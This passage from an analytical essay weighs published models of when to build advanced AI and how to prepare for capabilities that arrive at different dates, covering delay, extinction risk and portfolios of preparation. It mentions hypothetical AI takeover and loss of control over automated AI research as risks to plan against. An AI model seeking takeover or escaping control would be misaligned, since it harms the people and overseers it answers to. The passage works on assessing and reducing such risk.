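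The 10% is an important assumption. After an ability arrives, its hazard rate falls by 29% a year, so the model assumes that people prepare much faster once the danger is real. This is plausible because defenders can then study actual attacks. If people could prepare as fast in advance, a one-year delay before any ability arrives would cut the total risk to 13.3%. If they did nothing with the extra year, the delay would postpone the danger without reducing it.

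The model also leaves out the benefits of AI. If the only aim is to maximise expected value, a delay that lowers the risk by 1.7 points is worthwhile when the harm from a disaster would be more than 60 times the benefits lost that year. Once ability A has arrived and the reduction is only 1.2 points, the harm would have to be more than 84 times those benefits. Some of the lost benefits might be defences, such as AI that finds software flaws or speeds up vaccine research, in which case a delay could raise later hazard rates instead of lowering them.

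Other omissions could push the answer in either direction. The model treats the arrival dates as known. It also treats the disasters as independent, which ignores common causes such as a leaked AI system. It counts an epidemic and a week without hospital computers equally. Hazard rates might also rise before they fall, for example if a developer first restricts an ability to trusted users and an open-weight model then makes it available to everyone.

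### Published models of when to build advanced AI

Published work on timing mostly treats advanced AI as one event. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) asks whether delaying superintelligence would lower the total risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. It uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks, from *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as people remain exposed to it. McAleese classes superintelligence as a step risk, which comes from a single dangerous transition. If the transition goes well, the superintelligence removes all other risks.

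He guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research on aligning AI with human interests lowers this by about one percentage point. He would therefore delay superintelligence while each year without it adds less than about one point of other risk. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 points a year, so only dangers that people create could outweigh the benefit of waiting.

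The rule is slightly too strict, because it adds risks that overlap. Let q be the risk from building superintelligence now, d the reduction from waiting a year and s the other risk during that year. Humanity survives with probability 1 − q if it builds now and (1 − s)(1 − q + d) if it waits. Waiting is therefore better when

s < d / (1 − q + d).

With q at 50% and d at one percentage point, the limit is about 2% a year instead of 1%, because a catastrophe during the delay makes a difference only in the futures where superintelligence would have gone well. On these numbers, that is about half of them.

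If AI capabilities arrive on different dates, AI adds to the other risks during a delay, because people can already misuse less capable systems. That weakens the case for delay, but probably not enough to reverse it on McAleese's numbers. If AI-assisted attacks had a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster, and one such disaster in 50 led to extinction, they would add only 0.04 percentage points of extinction risk a year. Delaying only superintelligence would let these less capable systems spread, while pausing all advanced AI would also postpone the dangerous abilities that had not yet arrived. The least certain part of the case for delay is still the guess that a year of research removes a whole percentage point of risk.

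Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for much faster growth. The event they consider is the arrival of AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might refuse to build such AI if the risk could not be eliminated.

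The result depends on whether wealth can keep improving people's lives without limit. In a much simpler version of the problem, let extinction be worth 0, a future without this AI 1, and a future of abundance u. The planner accepts a risk p only if (1 − p) × u is greater than 1, so

p < 1 − 1/u.

If abundance can make life at most 25% better, u is 1.25 and the planner accepts a risk of up to 20%. If it can make life up to 100 times better, the planner accepts a risk of up to 99%. Growiec and Prettner likewise find that the planner may accept the gamble if well-being has no upper limit, but they consider a limit more realistic. Even without a limit on well-being, the planner would pay a lot to reduce the risk.

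They do allow for extinction to come long after the AI arrives, but they treat the arrival itself as a single event. They also list 2027, 2032, 2033, 2040 and 2047 as expected dates for transformative AI from different sources. The 2032 date is from Metaculus and the 2047 date is from the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, so the listed dates are partly forecasts of different events.

In Growiec and Prettner's account, growth takes off once machines can replace people in all essential work. If AI capabilities arrive on separate dates, the largest economic benefit therefore comes with the last one, while serious harm can come with the first. Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and acknowledge that including these would raise the total risk.

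A planner facing several thresholds would also have options between building everything and building nothing. People might enjoy cheap software and better medicines from earlier capabilities and stop before the one most likely to allow a takeover. The last step would then add less benefit for much the same danger, which strengthens the case for caution. If almost all the gain does require full automation, the all-or-nothing choice is closer to accurate. The case for spending more on safety holds either way, because it depends on how much people would lose rather than on when the capabilities arrive.

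### Wide distributions and a portfolio of preparations

In his 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that people should stop choosing between short and long timelines and admit that the date could fall almost anywhere in a wide range. Well-informed experts disagree, and he thinks it unreasonable to be nearly certain that experts with other views are wrong. Many are also very unsure of their own forecasts. At the time of the essay, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after about 2050.

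Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between three and 100 years from now. The median alone leaves out most of what matters for planning. He recommends extra preparation for an early arrival, because that is when people would be least ready. But he thinks those already working on AI risk may neglect projects that take years, such as founding a research field. In his example, a book needs five years to have an effect. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

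The same calculation shows why the November forecasts matter. Someone who put the chance at 75% would value the book at a quarter of its original worth, and would need a very good reason to write it. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% for a similar event before 2028 is much higher than Kokotajlo's earlier figure. Ord's argument still holds, because informed people disagree and the main evidence is not public. But a wide distribution has to change with new evidence, and it should now put more probability on the next two years than it did when he wrote.

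Ord defends vague terms by pointing out that hikers who see a cloud around a distant mountain can plan for poor visibility, even though they cannot identify the exact step at which they will enter it. He grants that such terms become less useful as transformative AI gets closer. His examples of transformative AI are AI that could take over if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. These could happen decades apart, so part of the width of his distribution over arrival dates may come from combining several events.

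How people should prepare depends on whether a forecast describes one event or several. Suppose a chart shows half the probability in 2028 and half in 2045. If it describes one event with an uncertain date, preparations for 2028 have a 50% chance of being too early. If it describes two events that will both happen, people need both sets of preparations. A planner can tell these cases apart only if the forecaster draws a separate curve for each ability.

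Sarma and colleagues recommend linking each response to the kind of evidence that should trigger it. Security measures should depend on what AI systems can demonstrably do, while help for workers can wait for signs of job losses. Plans that assume a late arrival should change if AI can complete software projects of several weeks alone, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. This approach suits capabilities that arrive at different dates, but a trigger works only if the response takes effect before the harm occurs, which is more realistic for software fixes than for vaccines.

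The case against a broad portfolio is that crossing one threshold may determine what happens afterwards. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 and people lose control of it, preparations for persuasion in 2031 or robots in 2040 will be useless. Mowshowitz thinks a plan that needs more time than this is not a good plan. Much of the work aimed at an early arrival remains useful if AI arrives later, whereas work designed for 2040 usually doesn't help in 2027.

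This is a strong argument for giving the automation of AI research more attention than its probability alone would justify, but a weaker one for ignoring everything else. Mowshowitz also rejects plans that fail if 2027 passes without the crucial event, and hospitals need protection from hackers whether or not AI later automates its own development.

The share of effort that one threshold should get depends on how quickly extra effort becomes less useful. Suppose 100 people can work on either a decisive threshold or the other dangers, and the decisive threshold has a weight of 7 and the other dangers a weight of 3. If the value of the work on each grows with the square root of the number of people doing it, the best split is 7² to 3², or about 84 people on the decisive threshold and 16 on the other dangers. If the hundredth person were as useful as the first, all 100 should work on the decisive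 threshold.
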